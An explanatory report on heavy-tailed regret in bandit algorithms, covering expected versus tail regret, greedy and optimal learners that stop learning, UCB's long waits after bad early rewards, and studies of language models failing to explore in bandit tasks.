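# Heavy-tailed regret in bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms

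## Bandit problems, regret and the shape of its distribution

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random reward each time. It tries to collect as much reward as it can without knowing beforehand which option gives the highest average reward. Researchers usually judge such an algorithm by its expected regret, the average amount of reward it loses while it learns. Algorithms that make expected regret as low as theory allows have heavy-tailed regret, even though their average loss is low. Nearly all runs lose little, but a few settle on a worse option and keep losing reward almost to the end. Such runs become rarer only slowly as the length of a run increases.

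In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, a pathologist who thought it cruel to run a medical trial without shifting patients towards the treatment that seemed to be working. The name came two decades later, from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. Medical trials are still the standard example, although Lattimore and Szepesvári could not point to one that had used a bandit algorithm. Technology companies use bandit algorithms to place adverts, set prices and recommend news.

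### A trial of two drugs

Suppose a health service has two drugs for a common infection and a million patients to treat, one after another. Drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and drug B cures 50 per cent, but nobody knows either figure. After treating each patient, the doctors learn whether the drug they gave worked, but not whether the other drug would have.

Each drug is an arm, and giving it to a patient is a pull. Each pull yields a reward, here 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure, drawn independently from the arm's fixed distribution. The number of arms is K, and the horizon T is the total number of steps, here a million. An environment is a set of reward distributions, one for each arm. The gap Δ of a worse arm is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, so drug B has a gap of 0.1.

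Regret is the number of pulls of each worse arm times its gap, summed over the arms:

R(T) = Σ Δᵢ Nᵢ(T),

where Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the algorithm pulls arm i in T steps. If 5,000 patients get drug B, the regret is 500, the number of extra cures that drug A would have brought on average. The largest possible regret is ΔT, or 100,000. Because an algorithm's choices depend on the random rewards it has seen, regret varies from run to run. Expected regret is its average over all possible runs in one environment.

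This definition leaves out the chance variation in whether each patient is cured. Some papers include it by comparing the number of patients actually cured with the 600,000 that drug A cures on average. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) splits that difference into regret as defined above, which the literature often calls pseudo-regret, and the accumulated noise in the rewards. The noise averages zero, so both versions of regret have the same expected value. In a single run, though, the noise can be much larger than the pseudo-regret. Even if every patient gets drug A, the number of cures has a standard deviation of about 490, so a regret of 100 would be hard to detect.

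Noise alone is very unlikely to cause a huge loss. Simchi-Levi and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The chance that the total noise exceeds x is then at most exp(−x²/(2σ²T)). For rewards between 0 and 1, σ can be set to 1/2, and the chance of losing 90,000 cures to noise alone is at most about exp(−16,200). A loss of that size almost certainly comes from the choice of drug. Lattimore and Szepesvári also note that regret without the noise is arguably the better measure of an algorithm's skill.

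### Four algorithms

A bandit algorithm must both try each arm often enough to learn its value (exploration) and use what it has learned (exploitation). Three of the best-known methods for doing this can be described briefly.

- UCB, for upper confidence bound. Pull every arm once. From then on, take each arm's average reward so far, add an exploration bonus that allows for uncertainty, and pull the arm with the highest total. The standard bonus is σ√(η ln T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has pulled that arm and η is a tuning constant.
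- Successive elimination. Pull all remaining arms once each, in turn. Around each average draw a confidence interval, one bonus up and one bonus down. Drop for good any arm whose interval lies wholly below another's, and repeat with the arms that are left.
- Thompson sampling. Start with a prior distribution over each arm's mean and update it by Bayes' rule after every reward. At each step draw one plausible mean for each arm from its current distribution, and pull the arm with the highest draw.

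*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the bonus √(2 ln T / n), which is 0.53 for a drug that 100 patients have taken and falls to 0.05 after 10,000 patients. UCB never discards an arm, whereas successive elimination with two arms makes a single irrevocable decision. Thompson sampling has no explicit bonus. It explores because an arm with little data has a wide distribution, which occasionally yields a high draw.

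A further algorithm, KL-UCB, computes its bonus from the kind of rewards it expects, and for this it needs a measure of how quickly data can tell two distributions apart. That measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). Take a sample from P and ask how many times more likely it is under P than under Q. The KL divergence KL(P, Q) is the average logarithm of that ratio, or in other words the average evidence per sample for P against Q. For two normal distributions with the same variance it is

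KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²),

the squared difference of the means over twice the variance. For cure-or-failure rewards with success rates p and q it is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Between a drug that cures 50 per cent and one that cures 60 per cent, this comes to 0.0204. Evidence at that rate takes about 677 patients to reach odds of a million to one.

KL-UCB first pulls every arm once. At each later step t, for each arm with n pulls so far, it finds the highest mean μ for which n times the KL divergence from the arm's observed average to μ stays below ln t + 3 ln ln t. It then pulls the arm with the highest μ. The threshold depends on the current step t rather than the horizon, so KL-UCB is an anytime policy, meaning that it does not need the length of the run as an input.

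Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013) observe in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* that KL-UCB becomes UCB when the divergence is calculated with the normal formula. The two algorithms hardly differ for cure rates near one half, but they differ a lot for rare events. Between an advert that 1 per cent of viewers click and one that 2 per cent click, the true divergence is about 0.0031, while the normal formula with variance 1/4 gives 0.0002. Over a long run, UCB would therefore show the worse advert roughly sixteen times as often as KL-UCB.

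### The Lai-Robbins lower bound

How low can expected regret go? In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins answered this for algorithms that do tolerably well in every environment of a given family. For each worse arm i,

lim inf E[Nᵢ(T)] / log T ≥ 1 / KL(μᵢ, μ*) as T → ∞.

The expected number of pulls of a worse arm must grow at least as fast as log T / KL(μᵢ, μ*), where KL(μᵢ, μ*) is the divergence from that arm's reward distribution to the member of the same family that has the best arm's mean. If the family has many distributions with the same mean, the bound instead uses the smallest divergence to any member whose mean is at least as high as the best arm's. In the drug trial, the formula gives about 677 patients on drug B and a regret of about 68. These figures are only the leading term of a limit, so a real run of a million steps can deviate from them.

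Cappé and colleagues give a heuristic explanation of the logarithm. Suppose n patients have taken drug B and about half of them were cured. If B were actually slightly better than A, results that poor would still occur with probability of roughly exp(−n × KL). Abandoning B would then be a mistake, and it would add regret proportional to T over the rest of the run. To keep the mistake's contribution to average regret bounded, its probability has to be about 1/T, and setting exp(−n × KL) equal to 1/T gives n = log T / KL. An algorithm that stops exploring at this point will still make the mistake in about one run in T.

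An algorithm does "tolerably well in every environment" if it is consistent, meaning that its expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every fixed environment of the family. This rules out the rule "always give drug A", which has no regret when A is better but loses reward at every step when A is worse. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call a consistent algorithm optimized if it attains the Lai-Robbins bound exactly, including the constant 1/KL. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling are both optimized for standard families of rewards. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Lai published the first UCB rule in 1987 and proved that it attains the bound.

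Consistency and optimization both concern one fixed environment and a horizon T that grows without limit. Worst-case optimality instead fixes T and considers the environment that is hardest for that T. Telling two arms apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls of the worse arm, each adding Δ to the regret, so learning adds about 1/Δ in total, and smaller gaps lead to more regret. This holds until the gap shrinks to about 1/√T. Below that point the run ends before the algorithm can tell the arms apart, but even pulling the worse arm every time gives a regret of only TΔ, which is less than √T. At a million steps the hardest gap is around 0.001, and pulling the worse arm every time would give a regret of 1,000, which is √T. An algorithm is worst-case optimal if its expected regret is of order √T, up to smaller factors such as logarithms, even in the hardest environment for each T. With suitable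 tuning, UCB and successive elimination are both consistent and worst-case optimal.

### Behind the average

Two invented algorithms for the drug trial have about the same expected regret. The first has a regret of about 100 in every run. The second has a regret of 10 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 90,000 in the remaining run, because 900,000 of the million patients get the worse drug. Its expected regret is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 90,000, which is also about 100.

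The two have the same expected regret. A tester who simulated each a hundred times would probably prefer the second, because there is a 90 per cent chance that none of its hundred runs would be bad, and it would then look ten times better. But the health service treats its million patients only once, so it cannot average a bad run with good ones. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, describe expected regret as only a coarse summary for this reason, and also give the example of a trial that exposes a large number of patients to the worse treatment.

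The ordinary spread of regret is also a poor guide to such runs. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, Fan and Glynn report that the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling approximately follows a bell curve when T is large. With two arms, the curve has its centre at (2/Δ) log T and a variance of (8/Δ²) log T. For a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, the centre is about 276 and the standard deviation about 105. The approximation fails far from the centre. If it held there, a regret of 90,000, some 850 standard deviations out, would almost never happen.

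The relevant quantity is the regret tail, the probability that regret exceeds x, as a function of x. If this probability falls roughly as 1/x^κ, with κ positive, then κ is called the tail exponent. A loss ten times as large is ten times as rare when κ = 1 and a hundred times as rare when κ = 2. When κ = 1, losses between 1,000 and 10,000 add as much to the average as losses between 100 and 1,000. Regret cannot exceed ΔT, so any such tail has an end. A tail with exponent 1 that stops at ΔT is called a truncated Cauchy tail, after the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Fan and Glynn prove that optimized algorithms have this tail for many families of rewards.

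An exponent describes a tail on a logarithmic scale and omits constant factors. Tails of 1/x and 50/x have the same exponent, though the second makes every large loss fifty times as likely. Exponents therefore show how the risk changes with the size of the loss and the length of the run, but not how large it is in any particular trial.

In this literature, heavy-tailed regret is defined by the probability that regret is proportional to T, as happens when a run is spent largely on the wrong arm. Regret is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than exp(−T^c) for every c > 0, for example as a power of 1/T. It is light-tailed if the probability falls at least as fast as exp(−T^c) for some c > 0. Simchi-Levi and colleagues, who set this threshold, apply it to the worst environment for each T and note that it differs from the textbook definition. A probability of exp(−√T) counts as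 light here, but the textbook definition classes a tail that falls at that rate as heavy.

Heavy-tailed regret is a different subject from heavy-tailed bandits and risk-averse bandits, despite the similar names. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen, 2021) studies bandits whose individual rewards have heavy tails, but regret can be heavy-tailed even when every reward follows a normal distribution. Work on risk-averse bandits ranks the arms by a risk measure, such as a combination of mean and variance. In this report, the best arm is always the one with the highest mean, and the risk is that the algorithm fails to find it.

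### High-probability bounds

Some guarantees in bandit theory go beyond average regret. A high-probability bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most x", where δ is a failure probability chosen beforehand. The usual proof, as shown in Slivkins's textbook, defines a clean event, in which every arm's average stays within its confidence interval throughout the run, and bounds the regret on that event. Regret could be as large as T when the clean event fails, but this happens with probability at most 2/T², so those runs add almost nothing to the expected regret and the proof can ignore them.

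Such a bound constrains the regret distribution at only one point. The second invented algorithm has regret of at most 10 with probability 99.9 per cent. This is an excellent bound, but it does not limit regret in the other 0.1 per cent of runs.

Choosing a smaller δ changes the algorithm, so bounds for different δ do not describe the tail of a single algorithm's regret. As Simchi-Levi and colleagues explain, the standard construction puts ln(1/δ) inside the exploration bonus, so an algorithm with a smaller δ explores more in every run. This increases the regret bound only modestly when δ is 1/T or 1/T². For a light tail, δ would have to be as small as exp(−T^β) for some β above 0. The regret bound then grows as T^((1+β)/2), faster than the √T of a worst-case optimal algorithm. With β = 1/2 and a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 instead of about 1,000.

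## Greedy learners and the fixed chance of never finding the best arm

A greedy algorithm tries every arm a fixed number of times, often just once, and then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. It is UCB without the exploration bonus. With some fixed probability, it drops the best arm near the start and never returns to it, so its worst losses do not become rarer as the run gets longer.

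Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B does so with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The algorithm tries each arm once. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A gives 0 and B gives 1. A's average is then 0, while B's always stays above 0 because its first success still counts. The algorithm therefore pulls B at every remaining step and loses 0.2 on average each time. These runs add 0.15 × 0.2 × (T − 1) to expected regret, and the initial pull of B in all other runs adds 0.17. So expected regret is at least 0.03T, or 30,000 over a million steps, compared with about 32 from the Lai-Robbins formula for the same arms.

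The chance of failure is higher than 0.15. In another 15 per cent of runs, both arms return 0 on their first pull. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, the first arm to return a nonzero reward then keeps the lead for ever, and that arm is B with probability 5/12. This raises the chance of abandoning A for good to at least 0.21, before counting the runs in which both arms start well and A falls behind later.

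More initial trials make the learner less likely to miss the best arm. With ten trials of each arm, the probability that A fails every time is about six in a million, though the learner can also abandon A after a less extreme start. But the chance of missing the best arm still does not depend on T, so expected regret still grows in proportion to T, with a smaller constant.

Slightly more adventurous behaviour does not help either. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) models customers who arrive one at a time, see how two products did for everyone before them, and each make one choice for their own benefit. A customer may be optimistic or pessimistic about a product, but only within a confidence interval of half-width √(η/n) around its average, where n is the number of earlier purchases of that product. If the customers start with a moderate amount of shared data and neither product is close to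 always good or always bad, they all pick the worse product with probability at least roughly exp(−O(η)). When η is constant, this bound does not shrink as T grows, so regret is linear in T. UCB's bonus corresponds to an η that grows like ln T, which turns the bound into a power of 1/T, so its failures become rarer as T grows. A sequel, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), lets each customer make several choices in a row, which gives them some reason to experiment. For any fixed number of choices per customer, learning still fails with positive probability in every environment.

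### Optimal learners that stop learning

Herbert Robbins noticed the greedy trap in 1952 and proposed making the algorithm try every arm on a preset schedule, according to the history in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017). *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that even a perfectly rational learner can get stuck.

Rothschild's seller chooses from a finite set of prices, each of which is an arm, without knowing how demand depends on price. The seller starts with a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule, and follows the policy that maximizes expected profit over an infinite future, with profit discounted by a factor β below 1 at each step. The seller may, with positive probability, settle permanently on a price that is not the best one. Keskin and Zeevi credit Rothschild with the term "incomplete learning" for this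 outcome.

A small example shows why discounting matters. One arm is known to pay 0.5 on average. The other pays 1 with probability either 0.7 or 0.3, and the two values are equally likely at first. The discount factor β is 0.99. Let q be the learner's current belief that the second arm's probability is 0.7.

- Trying the second arm once costs 0.2 − 0.4q on average.
- If the arm is good, switching to it gains 0.2 per step. All later steps together count as β/(1 − β) = 99 steps, so the expected future gain is at most 19.8q.
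- The cost exceeds the gain once q falls below about 0.0099, which is odds of 1 to 100. The learner then goes back to the known arm, which says nothing about the other one, so q never changes again.

Each failure multiplies the odds by 3/7 and each success by 7/3, so a good arm reaches the stopping point if its failures ever outnumber its successes by six. This happens with probability (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6 per cent. An optimal learner gives up on a better arm at least this often. It may give up sooner, because the calculation overstates the value of another trial by assuming that one trial shows whether the arm is better. With β = 0.999, the minimum is about 0.05 per cent. The chance of a permanent mistake is therefore at least of the order of 1 − β. Since 1/(1 − β) is roughly the number of steps the learner takes into account, this resembles the rule of thumb from Cappé and colleagues that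 an efficient algorithm makes the mistake in about one run in T.

Later economists removed some of Rothschild's restrictions. Andrew McLennan (1984) let the seller choose from a continuum of prices, with two possible linear demand curves, and found cases in which the optimal policy still fails to learn. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved for a general class of discounted problems that beliefs always converge, though not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some of their cases.

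For bandits, Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a short general proof that optimal discounted learning is incomplete. Rothschild's earlier result covered only two arms with yes-or-no rewards, and Banks and Sundaram's 1992 result required a prior with finitely many possible values. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that people often quote Brezzi and Lai's theorem without saying that it holds only with discounting. F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting learns completely.

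### A price that gives no information

Real sellers rarely compute an optimal policy. They commonly estimate demand, charge the best price for that estimate, and repeat. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyses a Bayesian version of this greedy rule, without discounting, for a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves.

In their main example, a customer offered price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50 per cent chance of a sale, so whether the customer buys is no evidence for either curve. As the seller's belief in the second curve rises from 0 to 1, the greedy price rises smoothly from 0.78 to 1.33, passing through 1 when the belief is 2/3. A seller with that belief keeps charging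 1, because the sales at that price never change the belief.

Harrison and colleagues proved that when both curves are linear, the belief can approach this value but never cross it. Suppose the seller starts at even odds. If the second curve is true, the belief would have to pass 2/3 to reach the truth, so the seller is certain never to learn it, whereas the greedy bandit player fails only after an unlucky start. If the first curve is true, the seller fails with probability 1/2. In either case, a stuck seller loses 6 to 8 per cent of the attainable profit on every customer.

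The outcome depends strongly on the shape of the demand curves. In a second example, with S-shaped (logit) curves, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 0.54. It skips the uninformative price of 0.95, and the seller learns the true demand curve exponentially fast. In simulations with 500 customers, the greedy seller lost the equivalent of 27.4 customers' profit with the linear curves, and the loss was still growing steadily. With the logit curves, the loss levelled off at under 4 customers' profit.

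A small amount of experimentation is enough to fix the linear case. One remedy is to avoid prices close to 1. Another is to charge a test price whenever the belief comes near 2/3. Harrison and colleagues proved that either change keeps the total expected loss below a constant, however many customers come. With well-chosen settings, the test-price version lost about as much over 2,000 customers as the profit from four. Both remedies require knowing the uninformative price in advance, which is easy with two candidate curves and much harder with a continuum of them. Keskin and Zeevi later found the same kind of trap in a wider class of estimate-and-optimize rules. They also found that basing the estimates on a suitably chosen window of past data, instead of all of it, avoids the trap without deliberate experiments.

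### When greedy play works

The pricing examples suggest that, in general, a greedy learner is safe if its mistakes produce evidence that they are mistakes. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) turned this condition into an exact criterion in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Their greedy algorithm selects the environment closest to the data from a finite list of possible environments, then pulls the best arm in that environment.

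In the earlier example, A has a mean reward of 0.7 and B has a mean reward of 0.5. The list might also contain an environment in which A's mean is 0.4 and B's is still 0.5, which makes B the best arm. Slivkins and colleagues call such an alternative a decoy. An algorithm that settles on the decoy keeps pulling B, and the rewards it sees are consistent with the decoy because B has the same mean in both environments. If the algorithm knows instead that the two means add up to 1.2, no decoy exists, because a mean of 0.5 for B implies 0.7 for A, so every pull of B is evidence in favour of A.

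They prove, for normally distributed noise with variance 1, that greedy play has expected regret of order log T if the true environment has no decoy on the list. If it has one, and the algorithm starts with a single sample of each arm, greedy play stays on the decoy's best arm forever with probability at least exp(−O(K/Γ²)). Here Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between an arm's mean under the decoy and its mean under another listed environment. This bound can be extremely weak, since K/Γ² is 200 with only two arms and Γ = 0.1. The theorem therefore establishes that regret is linear when there is a decoy, but it is little help in estimating how often a real system would get stuck.

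It also shows that greedy play's successes are partly due to easy problems. Without decoys, any algorithm succeeds if it avoids arms it has confidently identified as worse. But decoys are usually present. Greedy play fails in almost every environment when mean rewards are a linear function of the arm's known features, and also when the algorithm knows only that similar arms have similar means.

*A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) studies bandits in which a single unknown number determines the arms' means. If every arm's mean varies with that number, every pull helps to estimate it, and greedy play finds the best arm with probability 1. If even one arm's mean does not vary with it, a greedy learner can settle permanently on that arm when another is better, and so can a learner that is optimal under discounting.

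Variety among the cases can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm receives facts about each patient that affect which drug is better, then chooses a drug. If patients differ enough, a greedy algorithm gives drug A to some and drug B to others, and both estimates keep improving. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two arms and sufficiently diverse contexts, the regret of greedy play grows at the best possible rate. They also proposed Greedy-First, which plays greedily until the data suggest that it needs to explore. In their simulations, it outperformed Thompson sampling and UCB. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for average regret under a prior. When contexts are diverse and rewards are linear in them,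 greedy play nearly matches the regret rate of any other algorithm on the same problem.

Slivkins and colleagues found that this success depends on the linear formula as well as on the variety of patients. The formula lets the algorithm apply what it learns from one patient to very different ones. If the algorithm can assume only that similar patients respond similarly, greedy play again fails in almost every environment.

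A very large number of arms also helps greedy play. Slivkins and colleagues note that earlier work showed its regret grows more slowly than T when there are many more than √T arms and their means are spread uniformly. The algorithm still discards good arms that start badly, but among so many it will find another that is almost as good.

### Language models as bandit players

A language model can also play a bandit: the prompt describes the problem and lists the rewards so far, and the model replies with the next arm to pull. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. Their main problem had five buttons. One paid 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others paid 1 with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 steps. They varied the prompt, for example by hinting at the need to explore, replacing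 the raw history with each arm's average reward, or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

Reward is noisy over 100 steps, so they also counted suffix failures, which are runs in which the model never chose the best arm after a given step. The table shows how often the model never chose it in the second half of a run. The reward column is scaled so that 0 means always pulling a worse arm and 1 means always pulling the best one.

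| Player | Runs | Never pulled the best arm in the second half | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning | 10 | 0% | 0.47 |

Over 100 steps, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, even though half its runs had abandoned the best arm. Some of its runs had found that arm very early and stayed with it, which gives a high reward over so few steps. In 20 runs of 500 steps, more than 60 per cent were suffix failures and the average reward was well below UCB's. GPT-4 failed about as often as the greedy algorithm, even though it chose the arm with the highest average reward so far in only about half of the steps.

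The prompt in the last row was the only one that worked. In a longer test of 40 runs with 200 steps each, its failure rate was 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when the model got the raw history instead of the averages. Ten or forty runs are enough to detect a failure rate of 50 per cent, but they could easily miss a rate of 1 per cent.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have shown similar behaviour. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly with probability 0.6 and 0.5. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to pick the same helper almost every time, and in many runs it was the worse one. Fifty rounds are too few for any algorithm to tell these helpers apart reliably, since even 50 questions to the worse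 helper would give evidence of only about 3 to 1 on average. The models therefore committed long before the evidence could justify it, though the runs are too short to show that the choice was permanent.

A strong enough prior stops a learner from ever trying the best arm, just as a bad first result does, and the arms' names can create that prior. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three language models on three arms with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the version without noise, a single pull of each arm reveals the best one, so bad luck plays no part. When the arms had random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB, with roughly 15 per cent of the largest possible regret, while OLMo-3.1 32B had 29 to 47 per cent. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 71 and 90 per cent, and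 OLMo's reached 100 per cent in a clothing recommendation task, meaning it chose the worst arm every time. These names had little effect on Gemini, whose regret was 17 to 27 per cent, but it rose to 56 per cent when the clothing labels themselves suggested the wrong choice.

A model's own account of its strategy is not a reliable sign of how much it explores. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly each written chain of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. For reasoning models, the rating did not correlate with two measures of how exploratory the choices were, and correlated only weakly with a third.

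One possible remedy is to train models on bandit problems. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them in runs of 300 steps. The trained models had lower average regret than the original model but more suffix failures. The original model's share of pulls on the best arm varied around a middling value across runs, whereas the trained models pulled the best arm either almost always or hardly at all in a given run.

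## How a few bad early rewards lead to a run of large regret

Unlike a greedy algorithm, UCB never permanently abandons an arm, because an arm's exploration bonus keeps growing while it goes untried, but the bonus grows very slowly. If the best arm gives low rewards in its first few pulls, UCB may not try it again for thousands or millions of steps, and it pulls a worse arm in the meantime. In *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007) warned that such algorithms risk far more than logarithmic regret. Fan and Glynn later showed that optimized algorithms incur such large regret mainly when the best arm starts badly.

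### One bad run of UCB

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.5 and arm B has a mean of 0, so the gap is 0.5. All rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. The version of UCB used here gives each arm an index equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current step, not the horizon, and n is the number of times the arm has been pulled.

In this run, A's first reward is −3, which is 3.5 below its mean. B's rewards are typical, and the table fixes B's average at 0 to keep the arithmetic simple.

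| Step | A's bonus | A's index | B's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.48 | −1.52 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 2.15 | −0.85 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 2.61 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 189 | 3.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

UCB pulls B at every step from 3 to 188. These pulls give no information about A, so A's average stays at −3 while its bonus grows with the square root of ln t. The bonus takes 90 steps to rise from 2.15 to 3.03, and it would reach only 5.26 after a million steps.

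At step 189, A's index passes B's and UCB tries A again. One ordinary reward of 0.5 is enough to lift A's average to −1.25 and its index to about 1.0, so UCB pulls A again and the estimate soon recovers. The 187 steps without A bring the regret to about 94, compared with about 21 in a typical run of the same length. If A's first reward had been −4 instead of −3, UCB would not have tried A again until about step 3,900, and the regret would have been about 1,900 instead of a typical 33.

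### The chance of a long wait

More generally, suppose that n pulls leave the best arm's average a distance a below the second arm's mean. UCB then pulls the second arm so often that its average settles near its mean and its bonus almost vanishes. It returns to the best arm when √(2 ln t / n) exceeds a, which happens at about

t = exp(na²/2).

For such a start, the average of the best arm's first n rewards must fall a + Δ below its true mean. An average of n of these rewards has variance 1/n, so the chance of this is about

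exp(−n(a + Δ)²/2).

Combining the two expressions, the chance of a wait of length t is about

t^(−((a + Δ)/a)²).

As a grows, the gap matters less in comparison, so the exponent approaches 1 and the chance approaches 1/t. This follows from the size of UCB's bonus, √(2 ln t / n). An average of n rewards falls short of its mean by more than this with a chance of about 1/t, and the bonus makes up only for smaller shortfalls.

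Thompson sampling leads to waits of about the same length. After n pulls, its distribution for the best arm's mean has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so a draw must land a√n standard deviations above the centre to beat the second arm. The chance of this is roughly exp(−na²/2) at each step, so the average wait is about exp(na²/2) steps. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (2026) describes the same problem in another randomized algorithm, where an underrated best arm has little chance of being pulled, so the bad estimate persists. The paper describes this as the main difficulty in analysing that algorithm.

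The next table applies the formulas to a single bad reward, with n = 1 and Δ = 0.5. The last column gives the exact probability that a normal reward falls at least a + Δ below its mean.

| a | Wait, exp(a²/2) | 1/wait | Estimated chance | Exact normal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 steps | 1 in 90 | 1 in 457 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 4 | 2,981 steps | 1 in 2,981 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 294,000 |

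The formula gives shorter waits than the example because it ignores B's bonus, which still makes a difference after a hundred steps. The estimated probabilities are less accurate than the waits, since the exact probabilities are 9 and 12 times smaller than the estimates, and 48 and 99 times smaller than 1/t.

Like any tail exponent, the 1/t rule holds only on a logarithmic scale, so the probability can remain many times smaller than 1/t. Comparing the two rows removes most of the constant factor. From the first row to the second, the wait grows by a factor of 33 and the exact probability falls by a factor of 68, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.2.

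Substituting a = √(2 ln t / n) into the estimated chance shows what the logarithmic scale hides:

chance ≈ (1/t) × exp(−Δ√(2n ln t) − nΔ²/2).

The second factor shrinks as t grows, but more slowly than any power of t, so it does not affect the exponent. It is largest when n = 1, so for normal rewards the most likely cause of a long wait is a single very low reward. With a gap of 0.5, the best arm goes unpulled for a million steps after one reward 5.3 below the second arm's mean, which has an estimated chance of about 6 in 100 million. Three rewards averaging 3.0 below that mean would have the same effect, with an estimated chance of about 7 in a billion, and so would 28 rewards averaging 1.0 below it, with an estimated chance of about 3 in 100 trillion. Long waits therefore mostly start in the best arm's first few pulls. After a thousand pulls, the chance that its average is even as low as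 the second arm's mean is about exp(−125).

Fan and Glynn used this reasoning to prove an upper bound for normal rewards by summing an expression of the same form over every possible n. In their simulations with a gap of 0.1 and 7,000 steps, the measured tail exponent settled near 1. The second factor matters less at that gap than in the examples above, partly because Δ is smaller and partly because more values of n contribute.

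### Underrating the best arm or overrating a worse one

A run could also go wrong if a worse arm looked better than it is. That error is far less likely to last, because the algorithm keeps pulling the arm and so keeps correcting its estimate. When an arm's estimate is too low, the algorithm does not pull it, so the estimate stays wrong.

In the trial of two drugs, drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and drug B 50 per cent. Suppose KL-UCB runs the trial with the simple threshold ln t, as in Fan and Glynn's analysis. If all n patients on drug A so far have failed to recover, A's index exceeds 0.5 only at about patient 2ⁿ, so each further failure roughly doubles the patient number at which KL-UCB next tries the drug. If the first 20 patients on drug A all fail to recover, the last of them is at about patient 500,000, and only those 20 of the million patients get drug A. The chance of 20 such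 failures in a row is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million.

For drug B to look as good as drug A over 10,000 patients, it would have to cure at least 60 per cent of them. The chance of that is at most about exp(−201), and those patients would make up only a hundredth of the trial.

As Fan and Glynn explain, an algorithm can incur regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, by underrating the best arm or overrating a worse one. Underrating the best arm takes about log T unlucky rewards. The chance of a run of bad luck falls exponentially with its length, so the probability of this is a power of 1/T. Overrating a worse arm takes a number of unlucky rewards proportional to T, so its probability is exponentially small in T. Normally distributed rewards have no lower limit, so a single extremely low reward can replace the log T moderately bad ones.

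Fan and Glynn also proved that the worse arms behave normally in runs of large regret. Take any optimized algorithm, any worse arm i and any tolerance ε > 0. Then

P(|average of arm i − μᵢ| ≤ ε, given that Nᵢ(T) > x) → 1 as T → ∞,

uniformly for x between (log T)^(1+γ) and (1 − γ)T, where γ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. In other words, if the algorithm has pulled a worse arm far too often, that arm's average is almost certainly close to its true mean.

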